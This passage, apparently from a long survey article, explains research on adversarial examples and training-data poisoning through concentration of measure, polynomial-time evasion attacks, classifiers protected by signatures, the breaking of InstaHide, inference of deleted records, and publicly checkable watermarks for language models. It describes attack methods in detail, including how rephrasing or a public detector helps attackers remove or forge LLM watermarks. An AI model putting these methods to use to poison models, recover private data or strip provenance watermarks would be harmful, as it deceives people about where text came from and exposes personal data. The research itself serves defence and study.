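Pr[d(x) ≤ a − t] ≤ exp(−2t²/n), and likewise for d(x) ≥ a + t.

An input is in the error region exactly when d(x) = 0. Setting t = a shows that the risk ε is at most exp(−2a²/n), so the mean distance a is at most √(n ln(1/ε)/2). The other half of the inequality shows that all but a fraction γ of inputs are within a further √(n ln(1/γ)/2). The total number of changes is therefore at most

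√(n ln(1/ε)/2) + √(n ln(1/γ)/2).

If a classifier has a risk of 1% on inputs with n = 10,000 coordinates and the goal is to make it err on 99% of them, ε and γ are both 0.01 and each square root is about 151.7. Changing 303 coordinates, or 3% of the input, is enough. With a million coordinates, about 3,034 changes, or 0.3%, suffice.

Making the classifier more accurate helps only a little. If the risk in the first example falls from 1% to one in a million, the bound rises from 303 changes to about 415.

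Other researchers had already proved similar results for particular spaces, including the sphere and the Gaussian distribution. Mahloujifar and colleagues showed that concentration alone is enough, so their theorem also covers many other spaces, such as the set of all permutations. Its constants are somewhat worse than those in the earlier results.

The theorem also implies that poisoning attacks exist, because a training set of m independent examples is a point with m independent coordinates. Suppose that 1% of random training sets of 10,000 examples produce a model that misclassifies a certain e-mail. By the same calculation, an attacker who sees the whole training set before choosing which examples to replace can raise this to 99% by replacing at most 303 of them with other correctly labelled ones. For an attacker who controls a random 3% of the examples, the earlier bound guarantees an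 increase only from 1% to 1.03%.

Researchers in robust statistics have designed algorithms that still work when a small fraction of the data is corrupt. The poisoning theorem is consistent with their results because those algorithms limit the overall error, while the attack makes one particular failure much more likely. A learner can avoid this only if that failure is extremely rare without the attack.

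### What counts as an adversarial example

The theorem needs a particular definition of an adversarial example. The classifier must mislabel the changed input x′ itself, so that h(x′) ≠ c(x′), where h gives the classifier's label and c the correct label. Many papers instead require h(x′) ≠ c(x), which compares the classifier's answer on x′ with the correct label of the original input x. Others only require the classifier to change its answer.

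The definitions agree when the change is too small to affect the correct label, as with slight noise in a photograph, but they can differ when the change is larger. Suppose the task is to say whether a random string of 10,000 bits has more ones than zeros. On average, flipping about 40 bits is enough to change the correct answer. A perfect classifier then changes its answer too. This is a successful attack under either of the common definitions, but under the theorem's definition a perfect classifier has no adversarial examples.

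This also limits how far the theorem applies to real systems. The 303 changes produce an input that the classifier gets wrong, but they may also have changed the input's correct label. The classifier may then be wrong because it kept its original answer. Anyone applying the theorem to images has to check separately that a person would still see the same object.

### Finding the attacks in polynomial time

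Concentration shows that a harmful change exists but not how to find it. An attacker could never try every way to choose 303 coordinates out of 10,000, because the number of ways has nearly 600 digits. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) showed that for inputs with independent coordinates, the difficulty of this search often can't protect the classifier.

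They adapted an attack on coin tossing. In these protocols, n parties each send one message, and the messages together determine a random bit. In 2018 Yael Kalai, Ilan Komargodski and Ran Raz had shown that an attacker who corrupts about √n parties can almost fix the result. But their attack took exponential time, and the attacker couldn't always choose between 0 and 1. An attacker on a classifier has to push towards an error, so Mahloujifar and Mahmoody let the attacker see each coordinate before deciding whether to change it. The attacker goes through the input once:

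1. At each coordinate, the attacker estimates how likely the input is to end up in the error region for different values of that coordinate. To do this, the attacker fills in the later coordinates at random and checks the classifier's answers.
2. If some value would raise this probability by at least about 1/√n, the attacker switches to it.
3. If the original value would lower the probability too far, the attacker replaces it with one that doesn't lower it.
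4. Otherwise the attacker leaves the coordinate alone.

Each switch in step 2 raises the probability by at least about 1/√n, and a probability can't exceed 1, so the number of switches is on the order of √n. The same method works for poisoning, where the attacker no longer needs to see the whole training set in advance.

The catch is that the classifier must already make a fair number of errors. To raise the risk from μ to ρ, the attack changes on average at most

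(2/μ) · √(n ln(2/(1 − ρ)))

coordinates. In the example with 10,000 coordinates and a risk of 1%, this comes to about 46,000, more than the input has, so the bound is useless there. With a risk of 10% it is about 4,600, still nearly half of the input.

Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019) removed this limit in *Computational Concentration of Measure*. Their algorithm, MUCIO, measures a change by how much it multiplies the probability of reaching the error region, instead of how much it adds. Going from 0.1% to 0.2% counts as much as going from 10% to 20%, so the attacker can make progress from a very small starting risk. The attack makes O(√(n ln(1/(εδ)))) changes, where ε is the initial risk and δ the chance that the attack fails. This number is optimal up to a constant factor, and the running time is polynomial in n, 1/ε and 1/δ.

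They also showed that an attacker who either fixes all the test points in advance or tests only points close to the original input needs exponentially many of them. MUCIO has to test points far from the original input, even though it is looking for one nearby.

The algorithm also gives a stronger attack on coin tossing. Suppose n parties each send one message and the result is 1 with probability only 1/n. A polynomial-time attacker who sees each message before deciding whether to corrupt its sender can make the result almost certainly 1 by corrupting about √n parties, ignoring logarithmic factors.

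Computational hardness therefore can't protect a classifier on such data if the classifier's risk is more than negligible, although Mahmoody and his co-authors later constructed other tasks where it can. The attacks rely on strong assumptions, namely that the attacker can query the classifier, find the correct label of any input and draw fresh samples from the data distribution.

### The Gaussian case

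Etesami and colleagues also found a polynomial-time result for Gaussian data, but only when the size of a change is measured as the sum of the changes to all coordinates. They left open the more natural case of straight-line distance, where concentration is much stronger because the distance to a set of a given probability doesn't grow with the number of coordinates.

Beigi and colleagues settled this question in 2025. For any set with Gaussian probability ε, their algorithm moves most random points into the set by a distance of O(√(log(1/ε))), in time polynomial in n/ε. If the set has probability 1%, the average squared distance can be brought close to 2 ln(100), or about 9.2, so a point typically moves about 3. A random Gaussian point with 10,000 coordinates is about 100 from the origin, so this move is relatively small.

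They treated the task as *optimal transport*, the problem of turning one distribution into another while moving points as little as possible. The first distribution is the Gaussian, and the second is the same Gaussian restricted to the target set. The algorithm chooses the new coordinates one at a time. For each coordinate, it puts the original value in a list with some fresh random values, then draws a second list of values that the coordinate takes inside the target set, given the new coordinates chosen so far. It pairs the two lists so that the values move as little as possible overall, and the value paired with the original becomes the new coordinate. Longer lists bring the total movement closer to the minimum.

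If the target set is a classifier's error region, the algorithm is an evasion attack. It applies to any classifier whose inputs follow a Gaussian distribution. The approach also works for points spread evenly over a cube or a sphere.

### Are real data concentrated?

The main objection to these results is that real data may be nothing like the data they assume. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours, so they are far from independent. Images might also form well-separated groups, and a classifier's errors could then be confined to a small region far from most other images.

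*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019), by Mahloujifar, Zhang, Mahmoody and David Evans, developed a way to test this on actual data sets. The method searches for a set that contains a given share of the images, say 1%, but has as few other images as possible within the attacker's reach. If few other images are within reach, a classifier that erred only on that set would be fairly robust, so concentration can't be what makes robust classification impossible.

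They searched only through simple sets, such as unions of balls or boxes, and allowed more complicated ones as the number of images grew. Searching through every possible set would be infeasible. It would also be misleading, because with a limited number of images one could always draw a complicated set that avoided the neighbours in the sample but not those in the full distribution. They proved that with the restricted search, the estimate converges to the true concentration as the number of images grows.

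They applied the method to several image benchmarks, including MNIST's handwritten digits and CIFAR-10's small photographs. The limits they found were well above the robustness that trained models had achieved, so concentration alone doesn't explain why those models are easy to fool. A robust classifier may still be hard to train, because the search finds a harmless place for errors but doesn't produce a classifier that makes its errors there.

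Later researchers refined the measurement. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) replaces the balls and boxes with half-spaces, which contain everything on one side of a flat boundary. For a Gaussian distribution under straight-line distance, half-spaces are the sets with the fewest neighbours. They gave tighter estimates on image data, but concentration still could not explain the weakness of trained models.

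Both measurements ignore the labels, so the best set found may consist of images that no sensible classifier would get wrong. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) limits the search to sets of images whose labels are relatively uncertain, since real classifiers tend to misclassify ambiguous images. This gives a more realistic estimate of how robust a classifier could be.

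## Cryptographic tools applied to learning systems

The polynomial-time attacks described above work on inputs with independent coordinates. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) showed that, for some other kinds of data, computational hardness can protect a classifier.

### A classifier protected by signatures

The construction starts with any classifier that is usually right but easy to fool. Suppose it gets 1% of images wrong, and an attacker with unlimited computing time can raise this to 90% by changing at most 20 bits of each image. The new task has the same images and labels, but every image comes with a digital signature. To generate an example:

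1. Draw an image and its label from the original task.
2. Create a fresh pair of keys, a secret one for signing and a public one for checking signatures.
3. Sign the image with the secret key and throw that key away.
4. Attach the signature and the public key to the image. Store the public key in an error-correcting code, which adds enough redundancy to recover the key even if many of its bits are wrong.

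The new classifier checks the signature first. If the signature is valid, it gives the old classifier's answer for the image. If not, it reports tampering, and the attack counts as failed.

Changing the image makes the signature invalid, and a polynomial-time attacker can't forge a new one. The attacker could sign the changed image with a different key, but because of the error-correcting code, swapping the public key takes more changes than the rules allow. Changing only the signature doesn't affect the label. The error rate under attack therefore stays at about 1%.

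An attacker with unlimited time can change 20 bits of the image and then try every possible signature until one is valid. With 500-bit signatures, this attacker needs at most 520 changes to fool the classifier on 90% of inputs. The code can be long enough to withstand 5,000 changes, so a polynomial-time attacker fails even with almost ten times as many.

A single key pair for the whole task would be simpler, but someone would have to give the learner the public key separately, and only the holder of the secret key could generate examples.

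Some classifiers, such as one that reads traffic signs for a car, can't refuse to answer. For this case Garg and colleagues built a second task, in which the label is 1 if the attached signature is valid and 0 otherwise. Each input contains many copies of the signature, and the classifier answers 1 if any copy is valid. To turn a 1 into a 0, the attacker would have to spoil every copy, which takes too many changes. Turning a 0 into a 1 takes only one valid signature, but a polynomial-time attacker can't forge one. An attacker with unlimited time can, and can therefore make the classifier answer 1 on every input, which is no better than tossing a coin.

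Both tasks are very artificial; real traffic signs, for example, don't carry signatures. The first construction leaves the original classifier as easy to fool as before, and it doesn't protect against someone who makes up a whole input, since anyone can create a pair of keys and sign an image.

Garg and colleagues accept that critics may call the example ad hoc, but point out that nobody had previously proved that computational hardness could help robust learning. If sufficiently strong one-way functions exist, there can be no general theorem that efficient attackers find adversarial examples whenever such examples exist. The earlier attacks don't contradict this, because a signature depends on the whole image, so the coordinates are far from independent.

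They also proved a converse. Suppose attackers with unlimited time do noticeably better against some classifier than polynomial-time attackers do. One can then train the classifier, draw a test input and write the statement "a small change to this input fools the classifier" as a logical formula. Combining many such formulas gives instances of SAT that almost always have a solution, although no efficient algorithm can find it. Any protection that relies on attackers' limited computing time therefore requires NP problems that are hard on average, a stronger condition than P ≠ NP. Garg and colleagues left open whether it also requires one-way functions, and whether hardness can protect a natural task such as image classification.

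### Training on disguised data

A hospital may want another company to train a model on its scans without seeing them. Cryptographic protocols for computing on secret data can do this, but they are slow. The idea of *instance encoding* is to use less computation by having the hospital scramble the scans once and the company train an ordinary model on the scrambled versions.

InstaHide, a 2020 scheme by Huang, Song, Li and Arora, was the best-known example and won second place in that year's Bell Labs Prize. It blends two private images with several public ones, using random weights, and then flips the sign of each pixel value at random. It blends the two private labels with the same weights. Its designers claimed that breaking it would take on the order of Pᵏ steps, where P is the number of public images and k the number of images in each blend. With a million public images and k = 6, that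 would be 10³⁶ steps.

Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, with Mahmoody among the authors, broke it in under an hour. The designers had published a challenge with 5,000 encodings of 100 private images, using k = 6. The attack had four steps:

1. Take the absolute value of every pixel, which undoes the random sign flips at the cost of losing the original signs.
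2. Train a neural network on other images to recognise whether two encodings share a private image. It was right 91% of the time.
3. Use its answers to sort the encodings into 100 groups, one for each private image. Each encoding belongs to two groups.
4. Read the blending weights from the published labels, and search for the 100 images that best explain all the encodings, treating the public images as noise.

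The attack recovered nearly identical copies of all 100 images. Carlini and colleagues checked ten of them against originals they had obtained separately by breaking the random number generator in InstaHide's code. Blending in more public images would make the attack work better, because the average of more images looks more like simple noise.

Carlini and colleagues also proved a limit on every scheme of this type. By the usual cryptographic standard, an attacker who picks two data sets and receives the encoding of one should have almost no advantage over random guessing in telling which one was encoded. They showed that if a learner can reach even 51% accuracy from the encodings, some attacker has an advantage of about 1/(3n), where n is the number of examples. The two data sets need to differ in only one example, and that example can have the same label in both.

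The proof uses a *hybrid argument*, a standard technique in cryptography. It starts with two data sets, one labelled by some rule and the other by the opposite rule. An attacker can tell their encodings apart by training a model and checking which rule it has learned. The proof then turns the first data set into the second in about 3n steps, each replacing one example with another that has the same label. The attacker can almost always tell the encodings of the first and last data sets apart, so at least one step must give an advantage of about 1/(3n).

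For 1,000 examples, this attacker is right only about 50.03% of the time. That violates the cryptographic standard, but a hospital might accept it. Carlini and colleagues proved that an attacker has a much larger advantage against schemes that encode images separately from labels, if the same encodings can be used to learn many different labelling rules and the trained models work reasonably well on encoded images. The attacker trains a model for each rule and uses the models' outputs as a fingerprint of the image behind an encoding. Neither theorem rules out a scheme that only aims to prevent attackers from reconstructing the images. InstaHide failed to prevent this, but a different encoding might succeed.

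### What a deletion reveals

Privacy laws such as the European Union's GDPR give people a right to have their data erased. A company can respond by retraining its model without the person's record. Gao, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning*, showed that this retraining can expose the deleted record.

Suppose users can work out the total of all the salaries in a model's training data. They learn little about any one person from the total alone. But if it falls from $5,000,000 to $4,940,000 after one salary is deleted, they can tell that the deleted salary was $60,000.

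To measure the risk, Gao, Mahmoody and their co-authors gave an attacker two records, one of which was about to be deleted. The attacker could query the model before and after the deletion and then had to identify the deleted record. Their attack picks the record on which the model's error grew more, because a model usually fits its training data better than other data.

Random guessing would be right half the time. On two small data sets, one of house prices and one of diabetes patients, the attack was right 99.8% of the time against linear regression and 100% against decision trees. It was less successful against small neural networks, with success rates of 80% and 72%. On classification tasks, its success rate against such networks ranged from 54% to 93%. The attack also worked against larger image classifiers when 100 records were deleted at once, so deleting in batches is not a reliable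 defence.

Attackers can sometimes use changes in a model's predictions to reconstruct a deleted training example they have never seen. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the most similar training example. If the label for some image changes after a deletion, the deleted example was probably the closest one to that image. The attacker collects all such images and takes a majority vote on each pixel to approximate the deleted example.

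Gao and colleagues tried this attack on handwritten symbols labelled by language and obtained recognisable copies of 40 out of 100 deleted symbols. The classifier assigned 35 of the copies to the right language. When they ran a similar attack using only the original model, the classifier assigned just one copy to the right language.

They also recovered deleted sentences from simple language models that predict each word from the previous one or two. Any word sequence that became less probable after the deletion must have occurred in the deleted sentence. These models are little more than tables of word counts, so the result is weak evidence about modern language models.

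In all these experiments, the company deleted the record perfectly by retraining the model from scratch. The leak occurs because the same person can query the model both before and after the deletion. *Differential privacy* adds enough randomness to training that no single record has much effect on the model. With strict enough settings, it provably stops all of these attacks, but it usually makes the model less accurate or requires more data.

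### A watermark that anyone can check

Mahmoody also co-wrote a 2025 paper that tests the safeguards of large language models, and he helped design a watermark, a hidden signal that shows a text came from a particular model.

Most watermarks use the same secret key to insert the signal and to detect it. Anyone who wants to check a text must therefore send it to the model's provider, who may have a reason to lie if the text is harmful. Publishing the key would let anyone put the watermark on any text. Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, solved this with digital signatures. Their method works as follows:

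1. The model writes a short opening block, for example 16 characters, in the normal way.
2. The provider hashes this block and signs the hash with the secret key. The provider then stores the signature in an error-correcting code and uses a second hash of the block to scramble the result, so that its bits look random.
3. The model writes another block, and the provider hashes it to a single bit. If this matches the first bit of the scrambled signature, the block stays. Otherwise the model tries again. Each try has about a 50% chance, so it takes two on average.
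4. The model continues in this way, with one block for each bit, until the text contains the whole signature.

To check a text, a reader hashes the blocks to recover the bits, unscrambles them, corrects any errors and verifies the signature with the public key. The reader doesn't need access to the model.

In the tests, a signature was 328 bits long. Each 16-character block holds one bit, so a text needs about 5,250 characters, or roughly 1,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model produces), to carry the watermark.

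The scheme is *distortion-free*, meaning no polynomial-time algorithm without the public key can tell watermarked text from the model's normal output. This holds because choosing a block to match a random-looking bit is almost the same as choosing one at random.

This requires *entropy*, meaning many plausible ways for the model to continue. Fairoze and colleagues assume that no continuation of a block's length has a probability above 2^(−α), where a larger α makes the watermark harder to notice. Real text sometimes violates this assumption. After "Tyrannosaurus", the next word is very likely to be "Rex", and if "Rex" gives the wrong bit, the model could keep retrying forever. Error correction lets it stop retrying and leave a few wrong bits, which the reader's software repairs. Allowing two such errors raised the length from 328 to 360 bits and made the slowest generations much faster.

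The scheme is also *unforgeable*, meaning that nobody without the secret key can produce a text that passes the check unless it shares at least one block of consecutive text with a genuine watermarked text. This guarantee is fairly weak when a block has only 16 characters. The signature covers only the opening block, so a forger could copy that block from a genuine text, read off the hidden bits, and write a completely different continuation that hashes to the same bits. Longer blocks would force the forger to copy more, but the watermark would then need a longer text.

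Fairoze and colleagues tested the watermarking scheme on Mistral 7B, a small open model, by having it continue news articles. GPT-4 Turbo rated the results on a scale of 0 to 100. Every method, including generation without a watermark, averaged between 27 and 40, and none was clearly better. The scores varied widely, so this test could have missed a small loss of quality.

Checking a text for the watermark took about 0.01 seconds, compared with 10 to 10,000 seconds for a secret-key scheme by Christ, Gunn and Zamir. But the program was given the signature's starting position, and would otherwise have had to try each possible one. Generating watermarked text was slower than generating ordinary text, but about twice as fast as with the secret-key scheme.

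The watermark's main weakness is that it is easy to remove. Each block's hash also depends on the blocks before it, so changing one word can scramble all the later bits of a signature. The scheme guarantees detection only if a passage about twice as long as a complete signature survives unchanged.

Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach (2024) raised another objection in *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users*. This scheme and its predecessors guaranteed that a watermark would survive editing only for a single response to a single prompt, but real users send many prompts and combine the responses. The objection applies only to removing a watermark, because the definition of forgery already allowed for many prompts. Cohen and colleagues proved that Christ, Gunn and Zamir's secret-key scheme does withstand repeated prompting.

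Fairoze and colleagues published a second scheme in 2025, showing that public detection can in principle survive heavier editing. But Milis, Sander and colleagues write in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) that the scheme is intractable to construct for low-entropy text. They conclude that no cryptographic watermark is yet robust, fast and publicly checkable at once.

Milis and colleagues instead studied ordinary statistical watermarks, which make certain word choices slightly more common, and measured how much a public detector would help an attacker. For one common type, rephrasing a text removed the watermark 70% of the time without access to the detector, 81% with yes-or-no answers from it, and 99.9% with a score for every token. Forgery almost never worked with yes-or-no answers, but with token scores, attackers succeeded 56% of the time by editing a tenth of the words.

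They propose using two keys and publishing only one. An attacker guided by the public detector changes only one half of the signal, and the provider can notice the imbalance. In their tests this caught most of the strongest forgeries. But only the provider can run the full check, so in a dispute readers would again have to trust the provider, the problem the signature scheme was meant to solve.

### Proofs of training

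A lender accused of unfair decisions may want to prove that it trained its model by an approved procedure, without revealing the model or its customers' data. In *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (2023), Garg, Goel, Mahmoody and colleagues built such a proof for logistic regression, a simple type of classifier. The lender first publishes commitments, which fix the data and the model without disclosing them, and then proves that the training procedure produces that model from that data. For a 4-gigabyte data set with 262,144 records, ordinary training took about one second, while producing the proof took about 70 minutes, excluding an untimed preparatory phase. The proof was smaller than 350 megabytes and took under half a minute to check. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes Kaizen, a system that produces short proofs of training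 for deep neural networks.
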